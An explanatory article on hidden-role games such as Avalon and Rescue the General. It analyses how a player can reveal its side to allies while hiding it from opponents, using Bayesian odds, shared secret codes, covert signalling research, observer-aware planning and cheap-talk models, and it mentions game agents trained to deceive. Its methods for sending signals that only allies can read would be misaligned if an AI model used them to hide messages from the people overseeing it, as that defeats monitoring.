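# Hidden-role games: concealing one's identity from adversaries while revealing it to allies

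## What is a hidden-role game, and who has to hide from whom?

In a hidden-role game, each player secretly receives a side or a role at the start, and at least some players do not know who their allies are. Mafia (also called Werewolf), Among Us and *The Resistance: Avalon* are popular examples. Players work out one another's roles from what they do, and some try hard to prevent this. Both allies and enemies can see nearly every move. For example, when a player's vote helps an ally recognise them, their enemies can usually see that vote too.

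In Avalon, Don Eskridge's 2012 card game, one character faces this problem from the start. Suppose that in a five-player game, Ana, Ben and Clara belong to the resistance, and Dan and Eva are spies. Ana holds the Merlin card, so she knows that Dan and Eva are spies. Ben and Clara know only their own cards. It is Ana's turn to pick three players for a mission, and a majority of the table has to approve her choice. The only team without a spy is Ana, Ben and Clara. If both spies vote against it, she needs Ben's vote and Clara's. But she can't simply tell them what she knows, because if the resistance wins its missions, the spies get one guess at who Merlin is, and they win the game if they guess right.

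An ordinary player who picked two companions at random would choose the clean team one time in six. If Ana proposes it straight away and argues hard for it, Ben and Clara get a good idea of whom to trust. But Dan and Eva, who already know that the team is clean, get a good idea of who Merlin is.

*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes two real games in which Merlin dealt with this in opposite ways. In both, people played online with DeepRole, the researchers' Avalon program. In one game, a human on the resistance side had worked out who the spies were after three missions, and grew exasperated with a teammate who kept rejecting teams that obviously had no spies. The teammate turned out to be Merlin, apparently feigning ignorance, and the resistance won. In the other game, a human Merlin openly proposed teams without spies round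 after round. The missions succeeded, but DeepRole, on the spies' side, then identified the human as Merlin and won. Two hand-picked games aren't enough to tell which approach is better. The cautious Merlin also took a risk, since voting against a team without spies might have let the spies win the next mission.

### Sides, roles and beliefs

A player's team, or side, is the group they win or lose with. A role is a player's private assignment, which determines their side and sometimes gives them extra knowledge or powers, so Ana and Ben are on the same team but have different roles. Private information is whatever a player knows that others do not. At first this is the role card, and later it also includes any secret moves.

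*Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the strictest definition of these games. Chance first draws a list t = (t₁, …, tₙ), which puts each of the n players on team MAX or team MIN. Every player sees at least their own entry, and the members of MIN see the whole list. MIN is therefore the informed side (the spies in Avalon, the mafiosi in Mafia), and MAX is the uninformed side, normally the majority. Some MAX players may know more than their own entry, as Merlin does in Avalon. When the game ends in an outcome z, each MAX player receives u(z) and each MIN player receives −u(z). According to the paper, the same model covers a computer network in which an attacker secretly controls some of the machines, and a chess experiment in which a player takes suggestions from two advisers, one of whom wants the player to lose.

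Payoffs of u(z) for one team and −u(z) for the other make the game zero-sum, so whatever one team gains, the other loses. In a general-sum game, gains and losses need not cancel, and some outcomes may be better for everyone. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) uses a looser definition, which gives each player their own reward and doesn't require anyone to know another player's role. This definition covers games with a third party who has a separate goal, and games in which even the spies don't know each other.

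Sane and colleagues use "observer" for any other participant who watches an agent. An observer's belief is the set of probabilities the observer assigns to the agent's possible roles. In five-player Avalon there are 60 ways to deal the roles. Ben, who knows only that he is an ordinary resistance player, sees six possible pairs of spies among the other four players, so he starts out giving each of those four an even chance of being a spy. Dan already knows everyone's side but not which of his three opponents is Merlin, so for him each has a one-in-three chance at the start.

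Moves change these probabilities. Suppose the first mission takes two players, Ben is not one of them, and somebody sabotages it. Ben can now rule out one possible pair of spies, the two other players who stayed at home. If he treats the remaining five pairs as equally likely, each member of the failed mission is a spy with probability 3/5, up from 1/2. If Ben had been on the mission, he would know who the saboteur was, but he would still have to convince the others that it wasn't him.

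### The rules of five-player Avalon

Three players belong to the resistance and two are spies (Avalon calls these sides good and evil). One resistance player, Merlin, knows who the spies are. The spies know each other, and one of them is the Assassin.

There are up to five rounds, each with one mission, and the missions take 2, 3, 2, 3 and 3 players in that order. The leader of the moment proposes a team, and then all five players vote at the same time and in the open. Three votes approve the team. Otherwise the next player becomes leader and proposes again, and five rejections in a single round hand the game to the spies. (Carminati and colleagues analyse a slightly different rule, under which the fifth proposal goes ahead without a vote.)

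Once the players have approved a team, each member secretly chooses success or failure. Resistance players must choose success, but spies may choose either, and a single failure makes the mission fail. Everyone then learns how many members chose failure but not which ones. The spies win if three missions fail. If three missions succeed, the Assassin guesses which player is Merlin. The spies win if he is right, and otherwise the resistance wins.

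A spy on a mission doesn't have to sabotage it, and sometimes shouldn't. If Dan and Eva go on a three-player mission with Ben and both choose failure, Ben sees two failures and knows they are both spies. If neither chooses failure, the mission succeeds for the resistance. They want exactly one of them to sabotage it, but they can't agree in private on which one.

Players may talk as much as they like. According to Dized's *The Resistance*, an online guide to Avalon's rules, they may lie about which card they hold, but they may not show it or describe what it looks like. The game depends on this rule because showing a card would prove a player's role, whereas a spy can claim to be Merlin as easily as Merlin can. In the game's publicity text, included in the University of Idaho Library's *The Resistance. Avalon* catalogue entry, Merlin must speak of what he knows "only in riddles". DeepRole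 does not talk, so when it plays Merlin it can hint only through proposals and votes.

Carminati and colleagues calculate that the Merlin role raises the resistance's chance of winning from 3 in 10 to 2 in 3 when both sides play as well as possible and players can send private messages.

Groups can add more characters. Percival, on the good side, learns at the start who Merlin is. If Morgana, on the evil side, is also in the game, Percival sees both her and Merlin but can't tell which is which. Mordred is a spy whom Merlin doesn't see. Oberon is a spy who doesn't see the other spies and isn't seen by them.

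### The rules of Rescue the General

In Avalon, the roles and the choice to sabotage are secret, but all five players see the same proposals, votes and results. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) introduces Rescue the General, a computer game for learning agents, designed so that players can also disagree about what has happened. Its main scenario, Rescue, has one red, one green and four blue soldiers on a map of 32 by 32 tiles.

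The blue soldiers have a marker that gives the direction of a general, and two of them must drag him to the edge of the map. The red soldier has to find and kill the general without knowing where he is. The green soldier is a lumberjack who collects points by harvesting the ten trees on the map. Nobody can speak. A soldier can only move one tile or shoot in one of four directions, and with the standard settings one hit kills. Red sees six tiles around it, and green and blue see five. Each soldier also wears its own colour, separate from the team colour, so others can remember what that soldier did earlier without knowing its side.

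How much an action reveals therefore depends on who is watching and what they know. If red fires east, the shot may look innocent to a nearby blue soldier who can't see the target, but it gives red away if blue knows that the general is standing there.

The payoffs are as follows. R stands for the points that blue has already collected in the current game.

| What happens | Points for blue | Points for red | Points for green |
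|---|---|---|---|
| The general dies | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Blue completes the rescue | 10 − R | −10 | 0 |
| The game hits its time limit | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| The lumberjack harvests a tree | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue reaches the general for the first time | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue drags the general nearer to the edge | (10 − R)/20 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows reward partial progress to help agents that are still learning, since a full rescue is hard to achieve by chance. Blue gets 1 point for reaching the general, then 9/20 for the first step towards the edge, and the rescue brings its total to 10.

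Aitchison and colleagues are not quite consistent about what red knows. In their description of the rules, no soldier knows any other's identity, not even a teammate's. But their default settings show red the team colour of every soldier it can see and hide team colours from blue and green, and their account of the Rescue experiments matches those settings. Under them, red is the informed side, like the spies in Avalon. A blue soldier starts out knowing only that three of the other five are blue, one is red and one is green.

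### Two meanings of "mixed-motive"

Researchers describe both of these games as mixed, but in different senses. Sane and colleagues call Avalon "mixed-motive" because of the position each player is in. A player shares interests with some of the others and has conflicting interests with the rest, and so may need to mislead some observers while coordinating with others.

The two teams' interests are completely opposed. A mission that the resistance wins is a mission that the spies lose, and no bargain could leave both sides better off. In the version of the game that Sane and colleagues programmed, the winning side of each mission gets 1 point and the losing side loses 1, with a bonus or penalty of 10 at the end. Carminati and colleagues note that the payoffs of three winners and two losers don't add up to zero, but that one can rescale them until they do without changing anyone's best strategy.

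Aitchison and colleagues call the payoffs of the whole game "mixed", meaning that Rescue the General is not zero-sum. Green can harvest all ten trees and score 10 without lowering anyone else's score. Even red's and blue's scores don't cancel exactly. If a blue soldier reaches the general and time then runs out, red has 5 and blue has −4.

This affects who would want to tell what to whom. A spy in Avalon has no reason to help the resistance find the truth. Green might well want blue to know it is a lumberjack, because it has to stay alive to harvest trees and blue loses nothing by leaving it alone. But red would also like to pass for a lumberjack. So although green's goal doesn't depend on the other two sides, its safety does. In training, green became more deceptive without being rewarded for it.

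### Which roles have to do both

The Avalon rows in the table are for games in which Merlin sees all the spies, and the soldier rows are for the default settings, where red sees team colours.

| Role | Must hide from | Must be recognised by | Both at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin | The spies, above all the Assassin | The other resistance players, as someone to trust | Yes |
| Percival | The spies, who could use him to narrow down Merlin | Ordinary resistance players | Yes, with less at stake |
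| Ordinary resistance player | Nobody, though it helps if the spies suspect him of being Merlin | The other resistance players, except Merlin, who knows already | Hardly |
| Spy who knows the other spy | The resistance, except Merlin | Nobody | No |
| "Blind" spy who does not | The resistance | The other spy | Yes |
| Red soldier | Blue, and green as far as it might give red away | Nobody | No |
| Blue soldier | Nobody, since red can see its colour | The other blue soldiers | No |
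| Green soldier | Nobody at the outset | Nobody as an ally, though it helps if blue knows it is not red | No |

In Avalon, resistance players try to show each other which side they are on while hiding their roles from the spies. The spies know from the start that Ana, Ben and Clara are in the resistance, so none of the three has any reason to conceal that. Ana could show Ben and Clara her side and still hide her role if she could prove her loyalty without showing any special knowledge. Often she can't, because the most helpful thing she can do for her side is to act on that knowledge.

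Percival has a milder version of the same problem. If he visibly follows Merlin's lead, the spies can use that to identify Merlin. If they work out that he is Percival, they can rule him out as Merlin, which in a game with three good players raises their chance of a correct blind guess from one in three to one in two. For the same reason, an ordinary resistance player benefits slightly from seeming to know more than he does, though the pretense may mislead his own side.

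The red soldier in Rescue has no teammates, so it can make its role harder to guess without confusing an ally, though the disguise might slow its hunt for the general. Rescue is therefore a good test of concealment, but red's side of it can't test whether an agent can conceal and reveal at the same time. Blue soldiers need to reveal their role, because two of them have to find each other before they can move the general. Red can already see their colour, so they give little away by being open about it. They may still want to hide the general's position from red, but that is information about the map rather than about a role. If Aitchison and colleagues had hidden roles from red too, as their rules describe and the game's settings allow, blue would have faced a problem much closer to Merlin's.

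Spies who know each other don't need to reveal their roles to each other either. They may still want to coordinate their plans, as Dan and Eva do over who should sabotage, but each can interpret the other's moves knowing they come from a fellow spy.

A spy who doesn't know the other spies has a completely different task. According to Dized, *The Resistance*, the game from which Avalon grew, has an optional "blind spies" rule, which Avalon lacks because it doesn't work with the special characters. Avalon's closest equivalent is Oberon, who also doesn't know the other spies. Carminati and colleagues exclude such cases from their theory, which requires the informed side to know all the teams. They list games in which neither side knows the teams as an open problem.

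Sane and colleagues programmed an ordinary and a blind variant of the five-player game. Neither has Merlin or a final guess, so the resistance has no informed player to protect. In the ordinary variant, each spy's private information includes a marker for the partner. In the blind variant, the marker is missing, so Dan starts with a one-in-four chance that any given player is his partner. He would like his partner, Eva, to notice him, but any vote or sabotaged mission that might alert her is also visible to Ana, Ben and Clara, who are looking for spies too.

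## When can one action inform an ally and leave an enemy in the dark?

Dan, the blind spy, wants Eva but not Ben to work out that he is a spy, and both of them see his vote. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, tightly limits how much a single vote can help him.

### Bayes' rule for two observers

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds that Dan is a spy are the probability that he is one divided by the probability that he isn't, so a probability of 0.4 means odds of 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. When an observer sees Dan take an action a, the odds change as follows:

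P(spy | a) / P(not spy | a) = [P(spy) / P(not spy)] × [P(a | spy) / P(a | not spy)]

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the action is from a spy than from anybody else. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log(likelihood ratio)

If Ben and Eva see Dan cast the same vote and have the same idea of how spies and other players vote, they both multiply their odds that he is a spy by the same factor. Suppose that a few rounds into the game, each thinks the probability that Dan is a spy is 0.4, and he casts a vote that is three times as likely from a spy. The odds rise from 2/3 to 2, so both now put the probability at 0.67. If he instead casts a vote that is only a third as likely from a spy, both drop to 0.18. Neither vote raises Eva's probability while leaving Ben's unchanged.

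When there are only two possibilities, as here, statisticians also call the likelihood ratio the Bayes factor. In their work on Rescue the General, Aitchison and colleagues instead use "Bayes factor" for the number that multiplies the probability itself. Here that number is 0.67/0.4, or about 1.67. Unlike the likelihood ratio, it depends on the observer's initial probability.

Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, prove a general version for any finite number of possible states of the world. In their model, a sender designs a public test to influence someone with different opinions. Both know how likely each result would be in each state, and neither rules out any state beforehand. The other person's belief after the test can then be calculated from the sender's belief after the test and their two starting beliefs, without knowing how the test was designed.

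Different starting beliefs can make things worse for Dan. At the start of the blind variant, Ben puts the probability that Dan is a spy at 1/2. Eva puts it at only 1/4, because she holds one of the two spy cards. Ben's odds are three times Eva's, and remain so after any vote they both interpret the same way. Open voting can therefore never make Eva surer than Ben that Dan is a spy.

An action can help Eva more than Ben only if they differ in what they believed beforehand, what they saw, whether they know a convention that gives the action its meaning, or what they stand to gain or lose from the resulting belief.

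Merlin can benefit when allies and enemies start with different beliefs. In ordinary Avalon, Dan already knows that Ana is in the resistance and only wonders whether she is Merlin, while Ben wonders whether she is a spy. The table lists two actions Ana might take, with made-up probabilities that each role would take them.

| Ana's action | Probability from Merlin | From an ordinary resistance player | From a spy | Ben's probability that Ana is a spy | Dan's probability that Ana is Merlin |
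|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Loyal, needs no special knowledge | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Loyal, hard to get right without special knowledge | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

With these numbers, Ana can easily choose the action that any loyal player might take, because it halves Ben's suspicion and gives Dan no information. The action that depends on Merlin's knowledge reduces Ben's suspicion less and nearly doubles Dan's probability that she is Merlin. The choice gets harder when the only way to win a mission is to use what she knows.

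### A secret code between allies

Now suppose that Dan and Eva share a list of random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, that nobody else has seen. In each round, Dan announces the next bit on the list. A player who isn't a spy has no list and would announce a bit at random.

Eva checks Dan's bit against her copy of the list. A spy with the list always matches it and anyone else matches half the time, so each match has a likelihood ratio of 2. Ben has no copy, so to him a 0 is as likely from a spy as from anyone else, and his likelihood ratio is 1.

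| Matching bits so far | Eva's odds | Eva's probability that Dan is a spy | Ben's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 4/3 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 8/3 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 16/3 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 32/3 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 64/3 | 0.96 | 0.40 |

A player without the list would pass all five checks only once in 32 attempts, and Eva would know from a single mismatch that he isn't a spy.

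The code needs a new shared bit for each message. If Dan and Eva shared only one bit and Dan kept repeating it, Ben would hear the same bit five times in a row. A spy would always produce such a run, but a random sender would do so only one time in 16, so Ben would end up assigning a probability of 0.91 to Dan being a spy.

Dan's bits also have to look like everybody else's, which is harder in Avalon because players don't vote at random. If resistance players approve nine teams in ten, then Dan's list has to contain nine approvals for every rejection, or Ben will notice. Most matches then give Eva very little evidence, since an expected approval multiplies her odds by only 1.11. On average she would need about eleven votes to get as much evidence as five fair bits give her, and some of those votes would go against what Dan wants for the mission.

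### Why allies who haven't met can't share a code

Getting hold of the list is the difficulty. Before anyone deals the cards, Dan can agree on a code with the whole table, but Ben is sitting there too. Carminati and colleagues reject one of the standard ways of solving team games on these grounds. It lets each team coordinate in private before play, which makes no sense when nobody has yet assigned the teams. (If one side did have a passphrase unknown to the other, its members would find each other in the first round.)

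After the deal, Dan would need to know whom to give the list to, which is what he wanted the list to help him find out. A private channel doesn't solve this problem. Carminati and colleagues point out that players with limited computing power can make private channels out of public announcements by using public-key cryptography, in which anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the key's owner can unlock it. Dan could then send Eva a message that Ben can't read, but he still wouldn't know whether Eva is a spy or a resistance player who will tell everyone.

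Merlin starts with a secret that the spies also know but Ben and Clara don't, so her enemies can read a signal based on it more easily than her friends can. Percival is better placed than Ben and Clara because, in a game without Morgana, he can assume from the start that Ana's proposals are well informed.

### Covert signals in human groups

Outside games, a common background often works like a shared list, even for members of a group who have never met. In *Strategic identity signaling in heterogeneous networks*, van der Does, Galesic and colleagues (2022) give the example of George W. Bush's remarks against the Dred Scott decision, the 1857 ruling that upheld slavery. Most listeners heard nothing unusual, but many evangelical conservatives compared that ruling with Roe v. Wade and heard a commitment to overturn the right to abortion.

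Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath (2018), in *The Evolution of Covert Signaling*, built a mathematical model of when covert signals do better than open ones. The "enemies" in this model are only people who differ from the sender and may come to dislike him. An open signal reaches a fraction R of everybody and shows each of them whether the sender is like them. A covert signal reaches a smaller fraction r of similar people, and nobody else notices it. Receivers like those they know to be similar and dislike those they know to be different. If they receive no signal, "generous" receivers stay neutral and "churlish" ones dislike the sender.

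People then interact in two settings. With free choice, they tend to pair up with those they like and avoid those they dislike, and each member of a pair earns 1 if the two are similar and 0 if they aren't. With forced choice, as when a teacher assigns two students to a project, pairs form at random. Both members earn 1, but a person loses d if the partner dislikes him, and a further δ if the dislike is mutual.

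Free choice always favours open signals, because they sort people better. Forced choice favours covert signals as long as the share of churlish receivers is below

(1 − s) / (1 − (r/R)s)

where s is the chance that two people are similar. If s is 0.1 and covert signals reach a quarter as many similar people as open ones, the threshold is 0.92, so covert signals win unless nearly everybody is churlish. If s is 0.8, the threshold falls to 0.25.

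When Smaldino and colleagues gave the two settings equal weight, small changes decided the outcome. In one run with s at 0.1, covert signallers took over the population when people were only slightly inclined to avoid those they disliked. Open signallers took over when people avoided those they disliked more effectively. A third set of values produced a lasting mixture. Covert signals did best when people often had to work with whoever was there, few of those people were similar, being disliked was very harmful and silence was hard to interpret. When most people were similar, making dislike more harmful wasn't enough to favour covert signals.

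The condition about silence also follows from Bayes' rule, because saying nothing is an action with its own likelihood ratio. If friends normally announce themselves, somebody who doesn't is probably not a friend, and a churlish receiver draws that conclusion about everyone.

The model assumes that outsiders never pick up a covert signal. van der Does and colleagues tested this with real tweets from the weeks before the 2020 US election. In their experiment, 481 people chose which tweets to share with audiences of ten, earning a cent for each like and losing half a cent or a whole cent for each dislike. From the reactions, the researchers estimated that open tweets got through to 80% of both sides, while covert tweets got through to 60% of the sender's own side and 50% of the other. Covert tweets in this experiment mostly just reached fewer people on both sides, with a gap of only ten percentage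 points between friends and opponents.

That can still be enough to make it worthwhile. At those rates, covert tweets earn more than open ones once opponents make up more than 40% of the audience if a dislike costs a cent, or 57% if it costs half a cent. When the number of opponents rose from one to nine, participants shared an estimated 0.73 more covert tweets per round. They also shared 5.4 fewer tweets overall, so their main response was to say less. The cost of a dislike had no clear effect, though it could change a participant's payment by at most 20 cents. Covert tweets also did not become more common when the "opponents" were more moderate or more radical members of the same party.

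Codes can also stop being secret as outsiders learn them. Van der Does and colleagues mention "Let's go Brandon", a coded insult to Joe Biden that soon everybody understood. Dunivin and Smaldino (2024), in *Dynamics of covert signaling*, model outsiders who gradually learn a group's signals. Depending on the risk of detection and the harm it causes, the signals all become permanent, new ones keep replacing those that outsiders have learned, or informative signals never appear.

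### Planning for observers who see different things

A player without a code can sometimes use differences in what allies and enemies see. Avalon's secret mission cards create such a difference. Suppose Dan and Eva, both blind spies, go on the first mission, and Dan chooses failure while Eva chooses success. Everyone learns that there was one failure. Eva knows it wasn't hers, so she is certain Dan is a spy. Ben, who wasn't on the mission, still puts the probability that Dan is a spy at only 3/5, as in the earlier example of a failed mission.

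Dan was lucky, though. He didn't know who Eva was, and three of his four possible companions belong to the resistance. If he had gone with Ben, Ben would have been certain instead.

In *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019) developed a way for an agent to deliberately exploit differences in what observers can perceive. The agent wants to show its goal, rather than its role, to a friendly observer and hide it from a hostile one. It knows which observer is which and what each can perceive. In their example, there are two packages at factory A and two at factory B, and a truck has to deliver two of the four. Both observers know this. The friendly observer has a barcode database and can tell which factory a package came from, but all packages look the same to the hostile one.

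There are six possible pairs of packages. If the truck collects one package from each factory, the friendly observer can narrow them to four. If it collects both from A, she knows which pair it is, while the hostile observer still can't rule out any of the six.

Each observer in this model keeps a list of the states the world could be in. After every step, the observer works out which states could follow from those on the list and crosses off any that don't fit the latest observation. At the end of a plan, some number X of the n candidate goals is still possible for the hostile observer, and some number C for the friendly one. The researchers score the plan by its goal difference:

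goal difference = (X − C) / (n − 1)

Taking both packages from A scores (6 − 1)/5 = 1, the maximum. Taking one from each scores 0.4.

Kulkarni and colleagues note that there is nothing to balance if both observers have the same sensors. This is the odds argument again, but that argument also requires the observers to start with the same beliefs, and the paper's definition allows different ones.

They give two methods for finding good plans. One is an integer program, an optimisation problem in whole numbers. It represents every possible action, state and belief at each step as a yes-or-no variable and finds the plan of a given length with the largest X − C. The other searches for a plan that leaves at least k goals possible from the hostile observer's point of view and at most j from the friendly observer's, with k and j fixed in advance. It adapts a method that handled one type of observer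 at a time, from the same three researchers' *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018).

The search starts from the true state and a very small sample of each observer's list. At each step it prefers moves that bring the agent closer to its real goal, make decoy goals seem easy to reach to the hostile observer, and make the wrong goals seem remote to the friendly one. It stops when the agent has reached its goal and both targets are met. If it runs out of moves, it enlarges the samples and starts again. When all goals are equally likely beforehand, a successful plan guarantees that the hostile observer gives the true goal a probability of at most 1/k and the friendly one gives it at least 1/j.

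The researchers tried this on 30 random problems in each of six standard planning domains. In the three small domains, including one with a robot that collects cans for recycling, the integer program found the plans with the largest goal difference, but the search was faster and found shorter plans. An ordinary planner that ignored the observers was fastest but hid the goal worst. The integer program couldn't handle the three larger domains. The search timed out on 7 of those 90 problems, and its average goal differences were 0.26 for stacking blocks and 0.24 and 0.36 for two transport domains. The search beat methods that only hid the goal or only revealed it.

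With five candidate goals, those averages mean that the friendly observer could rule out between one and one and a half more goals than the hostile one. The gap is modest, given that the researchers decided what each observer could see and gave the friendly one more detail. The observers were also rather easy to fool, because they ruled out a goal only when it was no longer possible. A detour that no sensible driver would make didn't count as evidence.

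The method suits Merlin better than Ben because it requires the agent to know who its friends are. It can also accommodate codes. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), which sets out the framework again, lists earlier communication and background knowledge among the reasons two observers may interpret the same behaviour differently.

### Talking to two audiences

Sometimes a speaker has to give two listeners the same information, even though the listeners have different things at stake. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, analysed when such a speaker would tell the truth. "Cheap talk" means claims that require no sacrifice, don't bind the speaker and can't be verified, like a player's claim to be Merlin.

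In their model, the speaker knows which of two states is true, and two listeners, Q and R, do not. Each listener chooses action 1 or 2 and does best if her action matches the state. The speaker gets v₁ if Q matches in state 1 and v₂ if she matches in state 2. For R the amounts are w₁ and w₂. He gets nothing from a listener who chooses wrongly, and his total payoff is the sum of what he gets from the two. A negative amount means he would rather the listener chose wrongly in that state.

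Suppose the listeners believe whatever he says. If he speaks to Q and R in public and the state is 1, he gets v₁ + w₁ by telling the truth and 0 by lying. So he has no reason to lie in public if v₁ + w₁ and v₂ + w₂ are both at least 0. In private, he has no reason to lie to Q if v₁ and v₂ are both at least 0, or to R if w₁ and w₂ are both at least 0. The numbers below illustrate the five cases that Farrell and Gibbons distinguish.

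| Case | v₁, v₂ | w₁, w₂ | Honest with Q in private? | Honest with R in private? | Payoff from the truth in public | Honest in public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | Yes | Yes | 3, 3 | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | Yes | No | 2, 2 | Yes |
| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | No | No | 2, 2 | Yes |
| Subversion | 1, 1 | −3, −3 | Yes | No | −2, −2 | No |
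| No communication | 1, −2 | 1, −2 | No | No | 2, −4 | No |

The most surprising case is mutual discipline, in which addressing two audiences together makes a speaker credible to both. A firm wants the agencies that rate its bonds to think that profits are high and its union to think that they are low, so neither would believe what it said in private. Both can believe a public statement, because any lie that pleased one would hurt the firm with the other. In subversion, a second audience makes the speaker less candid. For example, someone writing a letter of recommendation may be less frank with an employer if the candidate is going to read it.

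A player in a hidden-role game who wants an ally to know the truth and an enemy not to know it has positive v's and negative w's. If the ally matters more to her, this is one-sided discipline, and she tells the truth but the enemy learns it too. If the enemy matters more, it is subversion, and the ally can't believe her either. Public talk doesn't inform the ally alone in either case.

A player can still benefit from differences in what her listeners have at stake, because people with the same belief may act differently. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion and would like to keep both. Suppose that staying is worth 3 to an employee who gets the promotion, leaving is worth 1 to one who doesn't, and the wrong choice is worth 0. Each employee then stays if she thinks her chance of promotion is better than 1/4. If each thinks her chance is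 1/2, both stay, so the boss does best to say nothing, because a truthful announcement would lose him one of them.

This also means that evidence too weak to push a listener past her threshold doesn't change what she does. That does little to protect Merlin, because the Assassin has no such threshold. He has to name somebody at the end, and if each of his three suspects has a 1/3 chance of being Merlin, the slightest hint is enough to settle his choice.

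The model's results depend on its having only two states. With two, a speaker who would be honest with each listener in private would also be honest with both in public. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, added a third state and found cases in which listeners could learn something in private but could believe nothing in public. Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested the idea in a laboratory. Speakers conveyed more when honest talk was possible in theory, and adding a second listener changed what they communicated to the first.

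### Measuring who has found out

Whichever method an agent uses, the result shows up in what others come to believe about it. A simple measure is the ally's probability on the agent's true role minus the adversary's:

P(true role), according to the ally − P(true role), according to the adversary

The measure runs from −1, when only the enemy knows, to 1, when only the ally does. It stayed at 0 after Dan's vote in the open and rose to 0.56 after five rounds of the secret code. In the blind variant, it starts at −0.25 and rose to 0.4 after the failed mission. Kulkarni and colleagues' goal difference is nearly the same measure, but it uses counts of possible goals instead of probabilities.

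The two probabilities should be reported along with the difference, since 0.9 against 0.8 gives the same result as 0.2 against 0.1. The starting difference matters too, because it often favors the enemy before anyone has moved. When Ana is Merlin, the difference ranks her two actions correctly, rising from −0.08 to 0.04 after the action that any loyal player might take and falling to −0.10 after the one that depends on her knowledge. But Ana only needs Ben to know that she is on his side, not that she is Merlin, so his probability that she is on his side belongs next to the Assassin's probability that she is Merlin.

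Win rates can't replace this measure. In Rescue the General, Aitchison and colleagues trained some red soldiers with a reward for misleading others about their role. Blue soldiers facing them gave other players' true roles an average probability of 0.62, compared with 0.71 against ordinary red soldiers. Red was harder to identify but still usually lost, and its average score rose only from −8.7 to −7.2, on a scale where a win is 10 and a loss is −10. An agent can also start winning more often for reasons unrelated to its disguise, such as finding the general sooner.

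## What can a team achieve when its enemies know its strategy?

Ana, Ben and Clara can agree on a plan only before the deal, when Dan and Eva are listening too, so the spies will know the resistance's plan. Carminati and colleagues built their theory of hidden-role games around this problem. They look for the plan that gives the uninformed side (the good players) its best chance when the informed side (the spies) knows the plan and responds as well as it can.

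### Splitting each player in two

A plan for the good players covers only what Ana does if she gets a good card, because if she gets a spy card she will do whatever suits the spies. Carminati and colleagues therefore treat her as two players, Ana⁺ and Ana⁻. Ana⁺ plays when she is good, and Ana⁻ plays when she is a spy. A five-player game becomes a ten-player game in which five players are always good and five are always spies.

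Everyone knows which sides Ana⁺ and Ana⁻ are on. But when Ana votes, Ben sees only the name "Ana" and can't tell which of the two voted, so he is as uncertain about her side as before. The teams are now fixed, though, so game theorists can use the tools they already had for games between two fixed teams.

The split comes in two versions. In the uncoordinated version, each spy decides separately, as people at a table do. In the coordinated version, a single adversary sees everything the spies see and makes all their moves, as an attacker who controls several computers in a network would. This version has six players instead of ten. With only one spy, the two versions are the same.

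Between moves, the players exchange messages for R rounds. In each round, all players simultaneously announce a message to the table, each choosing from M possible messages. If the game allows private talk, they can also message one another individually. Everybody sees that Ana has sent Ben a private message, but only Ben can read it. Messages always carry the sender's name. The good players choose M and R, so they can make the discussion as long as they like or have none at all.

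### Why the usual equilibria fit badly

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone, which is a weak requirement for a team. Suppose Ana and Ben each choose left or right, and each gets 1 if both choose left, 2 if both choose right, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing left is a Nash equilibrium, because either of them would lose by switching alone, but as a team they should both switch.

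The usual remedy is to let teammates coordinate in secret before they play. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows the value of secret coordination with a small game in which everyone knows the teams. Chance picks a bit, 0 or 1, and shows it to one player, who then announces a bit in public. Her ally and her enemy each guess the bit chance picked. Her team gets 1 if the ally is right and the enemy is wrong, and loses 1 otherwise.

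Without a shared secret, the team can win at most a quarter of the time, for an average payoff of −1/2. If the two allies secretly toss a coin beforehand, the one who knows the bit can announce the true bit on heads and the opposite bit on tails. Her ally then always guesses correctly, the enemy is right half the time, and the team's average payoff rises to 0.

Bridge partners could reasonably toss such a coin, but in a hidden-role game nobody knows before the deal whom to toss it with.

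Carminati and colleagues therefore let each good player randomise, but only independently of the others, and define the value of a hidden-role game as

value = sup over M and R of [ max over x of ( min over y of u(x, y) ) ]

Here x contains a strategy for each good player, y contains the strategies of the spies, and u(x, y) is the good side's expected payoff. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the value is the highest chance of winning that the good side can guarantee. A hidden-role equilibrium is a set of strategies x that reaches this value or comes within a small ε of it. The definition allows this gap because a longer discussion might always help a little more, so there may be no best plan.

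Under this definition, a player gets no reward simply for hiding or for being recognised. Merlin's secrecy, for example, matters only to the extent that it changes how often the resistance wins.

### Why the uninformed side has to commit first

In hidden-role games, it can matter a great deal who commits to a strategy first. The order doesn't matter in ordinary two-player zero-sum games. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses at random, with each option equally likely, loses nothing by saying so in advance.

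If the spies had to fix their strategy first, the good players could pick a random 40-digit string and all announce it in the opening round. Because they choose the string after the spies' strategy is fixed, a spy could only guess it, with one chance in 10⁴⁰ of being right. Spies couldn't copy it, because everyone speaks at the same moment. After that round, every player would know who the spies are.

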